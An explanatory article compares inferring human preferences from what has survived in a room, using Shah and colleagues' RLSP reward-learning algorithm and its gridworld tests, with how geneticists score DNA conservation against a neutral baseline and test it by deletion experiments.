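# Inferring what humans value from what has persisted in the world

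## What the inference says, and the comparison with genomes

Inferring human values from what has persisted means learning what people want from the present condition of the places where they live, without asking them or watching them act. People repair and protect what they care about and try not to break it, so when something fragile has survived, that may be evidence of their preferences. A preference here is a person's ranking of outcomes, whether or not the person has stated it or acted on it. Computer scientists proposed in 2019 that household robots could learn this way. Biologists reason similarly about DNA. They look for the parts of a genome that have changed less than expected by chance, and suspect that those parts do something useful.

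In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) describe a visitor who walks into a room, finds an elaborate house of cards and at once starts to move more carefully. Their explanation is that somebody must have put a lot of work into the house, and would not have done so without caring about the result. Past experience does not explain the caution, since the visitor has presumably never been in this situation before, and neither does evolution, since hunter-gatherers did not come across giant card houses while foraging. Lindner and Shah concede that some visitors may want to knock the house down on sight, but even those visitors know that this counts as destruction.

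A vase is a simpler example, because people only had to leave it whole. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot whose owner, Alice, sends it to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest route. Alice forgot to mention it, and a robot built only to reach the door will go straight through it. But Alice has been walking around this room for some time, and the vase is intact. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, consider the possible explanations. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would certainly have broken it by now. If she had not cared either way, she would probably have broken it at some point. The remaining explanation is that she cared about keeping it whole. The carpets in the same room are no evidence of her preferences, since they would look the same whatever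 she thought of them.

### The four steps

Written out, the reasoning about the vase goes like this:

1. A feature of the world has persisted over some stated period.
2. It would probably have disappeared in that period if the people around it had been indifferent to it.
3. So someone kept it up.
4. So someone preferred its survival to its loss.

Persistence means either that a single object survives, like the vase, or that new copies replace old ones, as with a recipe or a style of roof. Upkeep means any human action that prevents or reverses the loss of a feature, including taking care not to break it.

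The inference depends almost entirely on the claim about indifference. The baseline loss rate, *b*, is the rate at which a feature would disappear among indifferent people. If *b* is the chance of loss in each month, the chance of surviving *t* months of indifference is (1 − *b*)^*t*. If an indifferent household has a 2 per cent chance each month of smashing the vase in its hallway, the vase has about a 30 per cent chance of lasting five years. Finding it intact after that time is therefore weak evidence that the household cares about it. It raises the odds by a factor of a little over three, even on the generous assumption that a household that cares never has an accident. If the monthly chance is 10 per cent, the vase has only about a one in 550 chance of surviving five years of indifference, so finding it intact is strong evidence. If the vase is in a locked cabinet, *b* is close to zero,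 and its survival for five or even fifty years is almost no evidence of what the present household wants.

The dust on the vase shows why the inference needs the claim. The dust may have been there as long as the vase has, but keeping a vase intact takes some effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a vase gathers dust without any effort from Alice, whatever she wants, so the dust gives no reason to think that she likes dusty vases.

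People seem to make inferences of this kind without training. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024), a review of the psychology, describes experiments in which people worked out what somebody had done from a small pile of cookie crumbs or an arrangement of blocks. A model that infers actions and goals from traces predicted their answers closely, but simple rules based on how the objects looked did not. People also allow for what would have happened with nobody around. They tend to take order as a sign that someone has been at work, but in a 2018 study by Schachner and Kim this tendency vanished, and even reversed, where gravity could have produced the order. In effect, they were using a null model, a description of what an observer would see if the cause under test were absent.

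These experiments mostly concern who made or moved something, and people may not be equally good at judging who *preserved* something. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that psychologists think people detect agents too readily, even positing supernatural ones. So the fact that people find the inference natural is weak evidence that it is sound.

### The same idea in machine learning

The robot version uses a few technical terms. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, and researchers use it to represent what an agent wants. A policy gives the probability of each action the agent might take in each state. Reinforcement learning trains a program to find a policy that collects a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it.

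Shah and colleagues write the reward of a state *s* as a weighted sum of its features, *r*(*s*) = *θ*ᵀ*f*(*s*), where *f*(*s*) lists the features and *θ* their weights. In the vase room, the features are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each of the doors. A negative weight on broken vases means that Alice cares about the vase, and a weight of zero, the null model, means that she is indifferent. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs a record of a person acting, but they use only the observed state, *s*₀, the condition of the room when the robot first sees it. Their algorithm evaluates the pasts that could have led to that state.

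Inferring Alice's preferences is useful because there are too many things like the vase for her to tell the robot about each one. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe an imaginary robot waiter that earns one point for every dish it serves. In its hurry it may tread dirt onto the furniture or knock over a cabinet of wine bottles. Its designer never thought to forbid either, because people are used to clean furniture and upright cabinets. AI researchers have known for decades about a related difficulty called the frame problem, in which a description of what changes must also specify everything that stays the same. People most easily forget that they have preferences about the things that stay the same, and those things also provide the evidence for an inference from persistence.

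### The genetic version

DNA is a long sequence of four chemical letters, which organisms copy and pass on. A mutation is a change in that sequence. Many mutations don't affect survival or reproduction, and biologists call these neutral. Whether a neutral mutation spreads or dies out depends on drift, in which chance in copying changes how common variants are. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes drift as random sampling error, in culture as well as in genes, and adds that in a small population even a harmful variant can become more common by luck.

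Other mutations do harm. *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics* (Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo, 2020) defines purifying selection as the process by which a population loses heritable changes that tend to lower fitness. A sequence under purifying selection stays much the same over evolutionary time. Biologists call a sequence conserved when it has changed less across species than they would expect at the neutral rate, which is the rate of change that mutation and drift alone would produce. They can also score how much less it has changed.

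| | In a genome | In a human environment |
|---|---|---|
| What persists | a DNA site | a feature, such as a vase |
| What threatens it | mutation | disturbance: accident, wear, decay |
| What counters the threat | purifying selection | upkeep |
| What to expect otherwise | the neutral rate | the baseline loss rate |

Age alone does not show that a sequence has a function or that people value an object. In *Splendor and misery of adaptation, or the importance of neutral null*, Koonin (2016) argues that biologists should start by assuming that any sequence evolved neutrally, meaning that it survived by chance and was not harmful enough for purifying selection to remove. He warns that those who skip this assumption keep looking for functions that don't exist. Someone who assumed that every object left in an old house was there because somebody wanted it would be making the same mistake.

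The closest thing in biology to the four steps is a definition. Sterner, Elliott and Wideman (2023), in *An account of conserved functions and how biologists use them*, say that a trait has a conserved function in a group of lineages (lines of descent) when four conditions hold:

- The lineages inherited the trait from a single origin in a common ancestor.
- It has contributed to survival and reproduction in the same way in each of them.
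- Heritable variation in the trait arose in each.
- The trait stayed constant because natural selection acted against its loss or modification.

The demand for variation is the one to carry over to vases. Sterner and colleagues hold that if no variation ever arose, a trait's constancy needs no further explanation. Likewise, the survival of a vase that nobody ever came near needs no further explanation. They also list rival explanations for a trait that shows little variation. The trait may be robust, so that mutations fail to alter it, or the lineages that did vary may have died out by chance before anyone could observe them. Both explanations also apply to vases. Some vases are too sturdy to break, and a person who looks only at the vases still standing will not see how many equally neglected ones were thrown away.

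### Two places where the comparison is loose

Purifying selection acts on populations of copies. When a harmful mutation appears in one organism, that organism leaves fewer descendants, and the older version of the sequence persists in the others. Upkeep can act on a single object, as when Alice glues the handle back on or moves the vase before the children come in. Selection cannot anticipate harm in this way because it can only act on variants that already exist.

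This matters for the quality of the evidence as well as for the mechanism. A biologist can compare the same sequence in many species and estimate the neutral rate from data. A robot in front of one vase has only one case, so it must get the baseline loss rate from prior knowledge about vases and people. Shah and colleagues assume the robot has that knowledge. They call the assumption unrealistic, and say that without it one can hardly tell whether humans produced a given feature of the room.

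The comparison is also loose at the last step, because a preference is a mental state and natural selection is not. A biologist who has shown that changes to a sequence lowered fitness can stop there, without showing that anybody wanted anything. The argument about people has to infer what somebody wanted from the upkeep, and that inference can be wrong. For example, a cleaner may dust carefully around a vase she detests because her employer pays her to.

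### Who has drawn the comparison

The robot researchers started from human effort rather than from genomes. Their premise is that people have been rearranging the world to suit themselves, so a room is already largely how its occupants want it when a robot enters. Upkeep may be evidence of what people want, but a lack of upkeep is poor evidence that they don't care. Shah and colleagues point out this limitation with the example of oxygen. People want it in the air, but it is there in spite of human action, so the algorithm would not detect that preference.

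Nobody appears to have used the genetic comparison in print to infer preferences. The nearest work is a 2008 study of canoes, *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, in which Rogers and Ehrlich asked whether the parts of a canoe that keep people alive change more slowly than the parts that do not. They used a survey of traditional designs to code 134 traits across ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. They classed 96 as functional, such as the way builders lashed on the outrigger, and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads and inlaid shell. For each pair of island groups, they calculated the share of traits that differed, leaving out traits that both lacked. Because one culture originally settled the region, bigger differences should mean faster change.

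The functional traits had changed more slowly than the symbolic ones. When Rogers and Ehrlich shuffled the labels "functional" and "symbolic" among the traits 10,000 times, only 56 shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one. They took this as a sign of purifying selection, in which crews in bad canoes caught fewer fish or drowned, and nobody copied their boats. The French philosopher Alain had made the same suggestion in 1908, writing that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats".

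Careful builders would leave the same pattern as a dangerous sea, which makes it hard to infer preferences from that pattern. Rogers and Ehrlich acknowledge that people would have taken care to retain designs that worked. They cite the archaeologist Stephen Shennan's point that when a small population keeps a trait despite drift, either the trait brings a strong advantage or people are taking strong measures, a form of upkeep, to retain it. A later discussion, *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, likewise finds it hard to separate selection on the structural features from biases in cultural transmission, meaning what people choose to copy and from whom.

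The decorations raise a different problem. The study uses their rate of change as the neutral rate, but Rogers and Ehrlich suspect that islanders changed them on purpose to distinguish themselves from their neighbours. If so, the study shows only that functional traits changed more slowly than something people had deliberately sped up, which is weaker than showing that they changed more slowly than drift. The islanders would also have cared a good deal about decorations that did not last, so fast turnover does not prove indifference.

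A blog post, *Does evolution conserve software code in a similar way to genes?*, applies the comparison to computer programs. Its author used the edit histories of four open-source code libraries to rank functions (here, named blocks of code) by how rarely they had changed. An edit counted as a chance to change only if it touched the function itself or code that calls it directly. This rule is useful because it keeps unused functions from ranking highly just for staying unchanged. One function in the library scikit-learn had changed once while the code around it changed 527 times. Across the four libraries combined, small general-purpose helpers made up 60 per cent of the top 50 functions from each and 36 per cent of the top 200. The author compares them with "housekeeping" genes, which are active in all tissues and make up 56 per cent of the thousand most conserved human genes, against 44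 per cent of the genome as a whole.

The post acknowledges that programmers' edits, unlike mutations, are not random. It also offers a mundane explanation for part of the result: helpers sit outside a library's main logic, so new features seldom require changes to them. To the extent that this is right, the helpers lasted because programmers had little reason to change them, and their survival is weaker evidence that programmers valued them.

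## How biologists score conservation and read function from it

Geneticists can estimate their baseline loss rate, called the neutral rate, by comparing the same stretch of DNA in many species, whereas a robot facing a single vase has to assume one.

### From aligned genomes to a score

The calculation goes like this:

1. A program aligns the genomes. It lines up matching stretches so that each column holds, for every species, the letter descended from one site in a common ancestor.
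2. Biologists estimate the neutral rate from sites that they think are free of selection. Some use old repeats, which are pieces of mobile DNA that copied themselves into an ancestor's genome long ago and then went inactive. Others use synonymous sites, places in a gene where a change of letter leaves the protein the same.
3. These sites give a length to each branch of the species' family tree, in substitutions per site. A substitution is a mutation that has spread through a whole species and replaced the older letter. The branch lengths add up to the number of substitutions to expect at one neutral site.
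4. The program estimates how many substitutions really happened at each site and compares that number with the expected one.

The last step takes some inference, because biologists mostly have only the letters of living species, and a site may have changed and then changed back. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome to be under Selective Constraint* (Davydov, Goode and colleagues, 2010) describes a faster version of an earlier program, GERP. It multiplies the length of every branch of the tree by a single factor, *r*, and finds the value of *r* that makes the observed letters most probable. If the tree predicts *n* substitutions, the inferred number is *rn*, and the site's score is the difference, *n* − *rn*.

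Suppose the tree predicts 4.0 substitutions at a site and the best value of *r* is 0.125. The inferred number is then 0.5 and the score is 3.5. Geneticists call these 3.5 missing changes "rejected substitutions". The name implies that the mutations occurred and purifying selection removed them, but the subtraction shows only that changes are missing. A site that has changed at the neutral rate scores zero, and one that has changed faster gets a negative score.

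Two other programs, phyloP and phastCons, use the same inputs. PhyloP scores each site by how improbable its pattern of change would be at the neutral rate. The score is positive if the site has changed less than expected and negative if it has changed more, and a score of 1.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.05. PhastCons treats the genome as alternating conserved and neutral segments and gives the probability that each site is in a conserved segment.

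Different programs mark different parts of the genome as conserved. When Davydov and colleagues compared GERP++ and phastCons on placental mammals, phastCons marked 4 per cent of the human genome and GERP++ marked almost twice as much. GERP++ covered 90 per cent of the positions that phastCons marked, but phastCons covered only half of those that GERP++ marked. The programs disagree partly because phastCons tends to break a long element into pieces and skip the weakly conserved letters in between.

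### Why the amount of elapsed change matters

An unchanged site may be strong evidence of selection or almost none, depending on how many substitutions would be expected without selection. If substitutions arrive at random and *n* are expected, a neutral site has a probability of e^−*n* of showing no change. That probability is about 0.02 when 4.0 substitutions are expected, and 0.61 on a short tree where 0.5 are expected.

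The same formula applies to the vase in the hallway. At a monthly risk of 2 per cent, we would expect 1.2 breakages in five years, so the probability of no breakage is e^−1.2, or about 0.30. The age of an object or a sequence matters only because it affects how many losses we would expect.

When a program tests a whole genome, a probability of 0.02 still leaves many neutral sites unchanged by chance. If all 3.1 billion letters of human DNA were neutral, about 57 million would be unchanged on a tree with 4.0 expected substitutions per site. Biologists can reduce this number by adding species, which lengthens the tree, or by pooling neighbouring sites. Ten adjacent sites on the short tree have 5 expected substitutions between them, and if they mutate independently, the chance that none has changed is less than 1 per cent. PhastCons pools sites in roughly this way, so it is more useful when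 the species are few or closely related.

The problem with short trees is clear in primates. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (Kuderna, Ulirsch and colleagues, 2023) reports 74.6 million positions in the human genome that have the same letter in every primate compared. *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023) reports only 3.6 million such positions across the 240 placental mammals aligned by the Zoonomia project. The two studies compared almost the same number of species, but the total branch length of the primate tree is only a little over a quarter of that of the mammal tree. Some of the extra positions may matter to primates and not to other mammals, but many have probably not had time to change. The 3.6 million are much harder to attribute to chance, which would have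 left only about 190 positions unchanged.

### What 240 mammals show

Geneticists use the word "constraint" for a shortage of change they attribute to purifying selection. Christmas and colleagues estimate that at least 332 million letters, or 10.7 per cent of the human genome, are under constraint. They got the total by comparing phyloP scores across the whole genome with the scores of old repeats and measuring the excess of high ones. Identifying individual constrained letters takes stronger evidence, so they can list only some of them. If they accept that 5 per cent of the letters they pick will be false positives, they can identify 101 million, or 3.26 per cent of the genome. If they accept 20 per cent, the share rises to 7.56 per cent.

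*Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) puts the total at 11.6 per cent, but only because it divides the same 332 million letters by a smaller genome. Ponting also points out that the 332 million figure is about a third higher than an earlier estimate of 253 million. The method finds 9.0 per cent of the mouse genome under constraint and 11.8 per cent of the chimpanzee's, and Christmas and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the difference is real. Among their five reference genomes, those with closer relatives in the alignment had more detectable constraint, so the mouse's share may rise as biologists sequence more of its relatives.

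The scores mostly match what biologists already know about what sites do. In genes, 74.1 per cent of the sites where any change of letter would alter the protein are under constraint, against 18.5 per cent of the sites where no change would. The three letters that mark where a protein begins are 24 times as likely as the average letter to be under constraint. Variants at constrained sites are also rarer among living people, which is a useful check because the human data were not part of the comparison between species.

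Eighty per cent of the constrained letters lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, where function is less certain. ENCODE, a large catalogue of biochemical activity in human cells, lists nothing for almost half of all constrained letters. Conservation is often the main evidence that these letters do anything. Christmas and colleagues grouped some of them into 423,586 short elements and compared these with separate maps of brain tissue. About 17 per cent overlapped stretches of open DNA, which often contain switches for genes. So at least some of the unlisted letters may have functions that nobody had looked for in the right cells.

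### Comparing living people

Comparisons between species miss sequence that became important only in humans. To find it, geneticists look for a shortage of variation among people. Chen, Francioli and colleagues (2023) did this in *A genomic mutational constraint map using variation in 76,156 human genomes*, using human DNA sequences from the Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD).

Random mutation should produce a certain number of variants that disable a given gene. If people carry far fewer than that, they probably cannot easily do without the gene. In gnomAD data, for example, the number of disabling variants in *PCDHGC4* was 14 per cent of the expected number. *CRISPR/Cas9 interrogation of the mouse Pcdhg gene cluster reveals a crucial isoform-specific role for Pcdhgc4* had independently reported evidence that the matching mouse gene is essential.

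Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to the whole genome, in windows of 1,000 letters. Their model uses each window's sequence, chemical modifications and surrounding region to predict how many variants it would contain if it were neutral. The score, called Gnocchi, is the expected number minus the observed number, divided by the standard deviation of the prediction. A window with 225 expected variants, a standard deviation of 15 and 180 observed variants scores 3.

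*The performance of genetic-constraint metrics varies significantly across the human noncoding genome* (McHale, Goldberg and Quinlan, 2026) reports a problem with the baseline. The researchers examined 693,270 windows that they had reason to think were neutral. With an accurate baseline, such windows would score around zero on average, whatever their composition. But windows rich in the letters G and C tended to score too high, even though the model already included GC content as a feature. Gnocchi still had the best average performance of the four scores they tested. But because its errors push some neutral windows up the ranking, McHale and colleagues expect it to be least reliable where it predicts the most constraint. They recommend publishing an estimate of the likely bias next to each score.

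The same thing could happen to anyone who ranks objects by how surprising their survival is. If the model overestimates the baseline loss rate of some features, those features will collect at the top of the list alongside the ones that people really protected, even if the baseline is right on average.

### How neutral sequence can look conserved

Some regions of the genome mutate less than others. Imamura, Karro and Chuang (2009), in *Weak preservation of local neutral substitution rates across mammalian genomes*, describe the neutral rate as highly dependent on location in the genome. If a program applies an average rate to a region that rarely mutates, it will count mutations that never happened as mutations that selection removed. Ponting notes that Zoonomia's methods did not account for known variation over stretches of about 10 million letters. When Davydov and colleagues changed the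 neutral rate by 10 per cent, the amount of sequence that GERP++ marked as constrained changed by about 15 per cent.

Genetic variation among people can help distinguish purifying selection from a low mutation rate. A low mutation rate produces fewer variants, but those that arise can still drift to ordinary frequencies, whereas purifying selection also keeps the surviving variants rare. Christmas and colleagues examined 4,552 elements of at least 20 letters that are almost perfectly conserved across the 240 mammals. The variants people carry in these elements are on average about 13 times rarer than variants elsewhere in the genome, which is hard to explain by slow mutation alone.

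Another process, biased gene conversion, can resemble selection more closely. When matching chromosomes exchange DNA during the making of eggs and sperm, the cell repairs mismatched letters, and the repair favours G and C over A and T. This bias can make a variant spread or disappear whether or not it helps the organism. Where the older letter is G or C, the bias helps preserve it.

Biased conversion also affects the neutral baseline. *Interpreting mammalian synonymous site conservation in light of the unwanted transcript hypothesis* attributes the widespread conservation of synonymous sites in mammals to a mixture of biased conversion, low mutation rates and selection. A program that uses these sites to estimate the neutral rate may set it too low and so miss constraint elsewhere. This is the reverse of the problem with the Polynesian canoes, where the decorations used as a neutral baseline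 may have changed unusually fast.

Neutral DNA can also lose variation when selection removes a harmful mutation nearby, because harmless variants on the same stretch of chromosome are removed with it. Geneticists call this background selection, and McHale and colleagues found that it raises Gnocchi scores in neutral windows. Similarly, a chipped jar may survive because it shares a locked cabinet with the good china.

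Finally, the alignment may be wrong or incomplete. About 91 per cent of the human genome aligns with at least five species in the Zoonomia data, but only 11 per cent aligns with 95 per cent or more of the species. Missing species shorten the tree, which weakens the evidence at a site. GERP++ drops a species from the calculation wherever that species has a gap, since gaps often come from errors in sequencing or alignment. But some gaps are real deletions, and dropping those species means that the loss of a sequence does not count against its score. The program also lowers the expected number of substitutions, so it does not treat the missing species as extra evidence, but the score still describes only how little the sequence changed in the species that kept it.

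### Functional sequence that the scores miss

A sequence can also have a function without being conserved. It may be too new, or some lineages may have replaced it with something else that does the same job. Geneticists call this gain and loss of functional sequence "turnover", and it appears to be common. McHale and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a quarter of the elements under purifying selection in humans are also under constraint in mice. Ponting cites an estimate that about half of all constrained DNA in placental mammals is specific to particular lineages.

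Kuderna and colleagues found direct examples by comparing primates with other mammals. They examined about a million sites where human DNA is open to an enzyme called DNase I, a sign that the site may help control a gene. Of these, 42 per cent showed constraint going back more than 100 million years, and another 11 per cent (111,318) showed it only in primates. They also tested three of the primate-only sites in human stem cells. In two, the human and chimpanzee versions activated a test gene more strongly than the mouse version.

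A working gene can become dispensable when conditions change. *CMAH*, a gene for an enzyme that modifies a sugar on the surface of cells, is intact in the other great apes but broken in humans. Christmas and colleagues found it inactive in 40 of the 239 species they checked, across ten separate lineages. Its loss protects against some pathogens, including a malaria parasite that infects apes, but increases susceptibility to others. The repeated losses do not show that the gene was useless to the ancestors that had it or is useless to the species that still have it.

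A lack of conservation is hard to interpret. Christmas and colleagues identified 15.6 million sites where proteins that control genes attach to human DNA, and only 12 per cent of them showed constraint. Ponting takes this as a sign that most such attachment does not affect how genes work. McHale and colleagues cite the same kind of difference between species as evidence of turnover, which would make many of the sites functional but recent. Both could be partly right, and we cannot tell from conservation scores alone how many sites are recent but functional and how many have no effect.

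### Deleting the most conserved sequences

Experimenters can test the inference more directly by removing a conserved sequence and seeing what happens. The obvious candidates are ultraconserved elements, 481 stretches of at least 200 letters that are identical in humans, mice and rats. *Are "Ultraconserved" Genetic Elements Really Indispensable?* (Gross, 2007) says the human and rodent lineages separated about 80 million years ago. *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* (Elnitski and Ovcharenko, 2018) recounts that the match was so close that researchers at first suspected human DNA had contaminated the mouse samples.

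In the first experiment, described in *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007) deleted four of these elements, each in a separate line of mice. They picked elements whose loss seemed likely to do obvious damage. All four could act as enhancers, switches that increase gene activity, and all were near genes important in development. The longest, at 731 letters, lies next to *Arx*, and male mice without a working copy of *Arx* die shortly after birth.

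All four lines of mice were viable and fertile, had litters of normal size, grew normally and survived as well as their littermates for the 25 weeks of the study. Ahituv and colleagues also ran 16 blood tests and examined the organs that the neighbouring genes affect, and found only a few small differences. One male had a single kidney. The researchers then checked about a hundred more mice of the same line and found two such animals in all, against none among 30 normal littermates. This difference could be due to chance, because if the true rate were 2 per cent in both groups, a sample of 30 would contain no cases more than half the time.

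Ahituv and colleagues concluded that extreme conservation does not necessarily reflect a function that an animal needs to live. That is fair for the four elements they tested, but testing four out of 481 cannot rule out that some of the others are vital. The conclusion also does not imply that the four do nothing. Ahituv and colleagues suggest that other enhancers may have compensated for the missing ones, or that harm might appear outside the laboratory or over more generations.

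Sequence conservation can reveal much smaller effects than a laboratory deletion experiment can. Ahituv and colleagues followed the survival of 16 mice from each line. An experiment of that size would not detect the effect of a deletion that caused its carriers to leave 1 per cent fewer descendants in each generation. But in a large wild population, the ratio of the deleted version to the intact one would fall to less than 1 per cent of its starting value within about 500 generations, because 0.99^500 is roughly 0.007. Purifying selection had tens of millions of years to act on these elements, so they could provide a small benefit even though the mice without them were healthy.

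Later mouse studies did find defects, though subtler than death or infertility. Elnitski and Ovcharenko discuss two of these studies and, as their title indicates, think the idea that animals can do without these enhancers has been overturned. The experiments support inferring function from conservation, but not inferring extreme importance from extreme conservation, as biologists had been tempted to do. Given enough time and a large enough population, a sequence whose loss reduces an animal's offspring by 1 per cent can look as well conserved in an alignment as one whose loss kills the animal. Similarly, a vase that its owner would grieve over and one that she would only be annoyed to lose may both stay intact for fifty years.

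The deletions also don't explain why every letter should stay the same, since an enhancer can usually tolerate some changes and still work. *Abnormal Dosage of Ultraconserved Elements Is Highly Disfavored in Healthy Cells but Not Cancer Cells* points out that no known role, whether as an enhancer, a binding site or a protein-coding region, requires conservation this strict. It suggests that the two copies of an element in a cell, one from each parent, may pair up and be compared. If so, part of what selection preserves would be the match between the copies.

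## How a machine can infer preferences from one observed state

In 2019 Shah and colleagues showed that, in simple simulated worlds, a robot that already knows how the world works can learn something about a person's preferences from the condition of a single room. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), considers many possible sets of preferences and calculates how likely a person with each set would have been to leave the room as it is now. It then favours the sets that make the room's current condition likely.

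### The vase as a calculation

Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time she could walk around the vase or straight through it. She breaks the vase on half of her crossings if she is indifferent to it, and on 2 per cent of them, by accident, if she is careful. The chance that the vase survives all five crossings is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, if she is indifferent, and 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, if she is careful. An intact vase is therefore about 29 times as likely if she is careful. A robot that initially treated the two possibilities as equally likely should now assign a probability of about 97 per cent to her being careful.

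If the vase is in a corner where Alice never walks, she leaves it intact with probability 1 whether or not she cares about it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the robot learns nothing about her preference.

Usually the robot will not know where Alice walked. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the vase having stood on her route, it has to average over the two possible histories. The vase then survives with probability 0.52 if Alice is indifferent and 0.95 if she is careful. The ratio is only about 1.8, so uncertainty about her route has removed most of the evidence about whether she is careful.

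### From one vase to any room

RLSP does this averaging over every past that could have ended in the observed state. It needs a model of how Alice acts, and the one that Shah and colleagues use makes her noisily rational: she usually does what is best for her but sometimes does something worse. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward she can expect from now on if she takes action *a* in state *s*. The probability that she takes it is

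*π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))

where *θ* is the list of weights in her reward function and *V*(*s*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two actions are equally good, she picks between them at random. If one is better by an amount *d*, the odds in its favour are e^*d* to 1. The indifferent Alice in the example has *d* = 0. The careful one has *d* ≈ 3.9, which gives odds of 49 to 1.

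The robot assumes that Alice acted for *T* steps before it arrived. The probability of any particular past is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of what Alice did and the probability of how the world responded. Adding up all the pasts that end in the observed state gives

*p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(past ending in *s*₀ | *θ*)

The baseline loss rate is the rate the model gives when Alice puts no weight on the feature. It has no symbol here.

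RLSP looks for the weights that make *p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) as large as possible, and it finds them by gradient ascent. It starts with a guess, calculates which small change to the weights would raise the probability fastest, makes that change and repeats. The direction of change is

∇ ln *p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(past | *s*₀, *θ*) ∇ ln *p*(past | *θ*)

For each possible past, the algorithm works out how the weights would have to change to make that past more likely. It then averages these changes, counting most the pasts that best explain the room under the current weights. In a world without chance, the change for a given past is the features Alice met along it minus the features she would be expected to meet if she started again from the same place with the current weights. If she broke no vases, and an Alice with the current weights would have broken 0.5 on average, the weight on broken vases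 should become more negative. In a world with chance, a further term corrects for outcomes that Alice could not have foreseen when she acted.

Even a small room has too many possible pasts to list one by one. Five actions to choose from at each of 20 steps give about 95 trillion sequences. Shah and colleagues instead use dynamic programming, which moves through time one step at a time and keeps running totals for each state. This works as long as the world has few enough states to enumerate.

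The vase example also shows why the algorithm needs a prior, an assumption about which weights are plausible before the robot looks at the room. The more careful Alice is, the more likely the vase is to be intact, so without a prior the estimate of her carefulness would have no upper limit. Shah and colleagues use a bell curve, which makes extreme weights improbable. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of *d* is about 1.2 after five crossings without a breakage and about 2.8 after fifty. The estimate therefore reflects how many chances Alice had to break the vase as well as how much she would mind, much as a conservation score depends on how many substitutions biologists expected.

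### Results in five small worlds

RLSP is awkward to test because a robot that followed only the reward it infers would tend to stand still. The method assumes that Alice's actions led to the observed state, so that state will nearly always score best under the inferred reward. Shah and colleagues therefore also gave the robot a task, with a reward that usually left out something Alice cared about, and measured how well the robot did by her full reward.

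They ran the tests in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares, and compared RLSP with three simpler approaches. One robot followed the task reward alone. Another was also penalized for changing any feature of the room from its observed value. The last was penalized under relative reachability, a 2018 method that discourages a robot from making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. In these first tests, they gave RLSP Alice's starting point.

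| World | Task reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, complete task reward | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, incomplete task reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
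| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the toy train world, a train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because the train's location was one of the features it had to keep constant, and a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave no weight to the train's location, because a preference about location would not help explain the room, but it learned to avoid breaking the train.

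The apple world tests whether a robot can discover a task by itself, so the task reward is zero everywhere. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. With RLSP, the robot inferred that she wanted apples in the basket and picked more, while neither penalty gave it any reason to pick one.

In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries and has one left, and nobody replaces the ones she uses. Both penalties treat using the last battery as damage. RLSP infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wants the train to run, so its robot delivers the battery. This is an advantage over protecting whatever is there, because keeping the train running uses up batteries.

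RLSP also wrongly inferred that Alice dislikes batteries, because a dislike of batteries and a wish for a running train predict almost the same state of the room. It also wrongly inferred that she slightly likes carpets, because her usual path crossed them, and that she slightly likes carrying apples. These errors did no harm in the tests, but a robot that acted on the supposed dislike of batteries might get rid of the spare batteries.

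The ratio is 1 for the far-away vase because Alice's route never took her near it. RLSP therefore gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase on the way to its own goal. The penalties protected the vase because they do not depend on where Alice went. A rule against all change protects things that people care about but never had occasion to protect, whereas a method that relies on evidence from their actions can miss them.

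None of the five worlds contains a fragile object that Alice didn't care about but that survived by luck. The tests therefore show that RLSP can detect Alice's preferences, but give much less evidence about how often it would infer strong preferences she doesn't have.

### When the robot has the history wrong

A real robot would seldom know what state Alice had started from. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a robot that considered every starting state equally likely, and it behaved at least as well as before in every world, though the weights it inferred changed. The weight on broken vases shrank because many of the pasts the robot now considered gave Alice no chance to break one. The weight on apples in the basket also shrank, since the basket might already have held one or two when she started. The robot no longer wrongly inferred a liking for carpets.

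The robot now also avoided the far-away vase, because it had to consider the possibility that Alice had started at the purple door, in which case her shortest path would have gone through the vase. Shah and colleagues count this as an improvement, and a robot that doesn't know where Alice started is right to reason this way. But it reached the right answer from a history that didn't happen. In this world Alice never went near the vase, so it would have survived even if she had been indifferent to it.

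The number of steps, *T*, matters more. If the robot assumes that Alice has acted for only a step or two, almost any goal could explain what she did, so the robot learns little. If it assumes too long a period, it still learns what to avoid but gets worse at inferring tasks. Someone who collected two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples much, because she could have collected many more. In the battery world, 100 steps fit the observed state only if Alice waited until the 98th to put the battery in, which hardly any reward function would make her do. With a badly wrong *T*, the robot did about as well as if it had followed the task reward alone.

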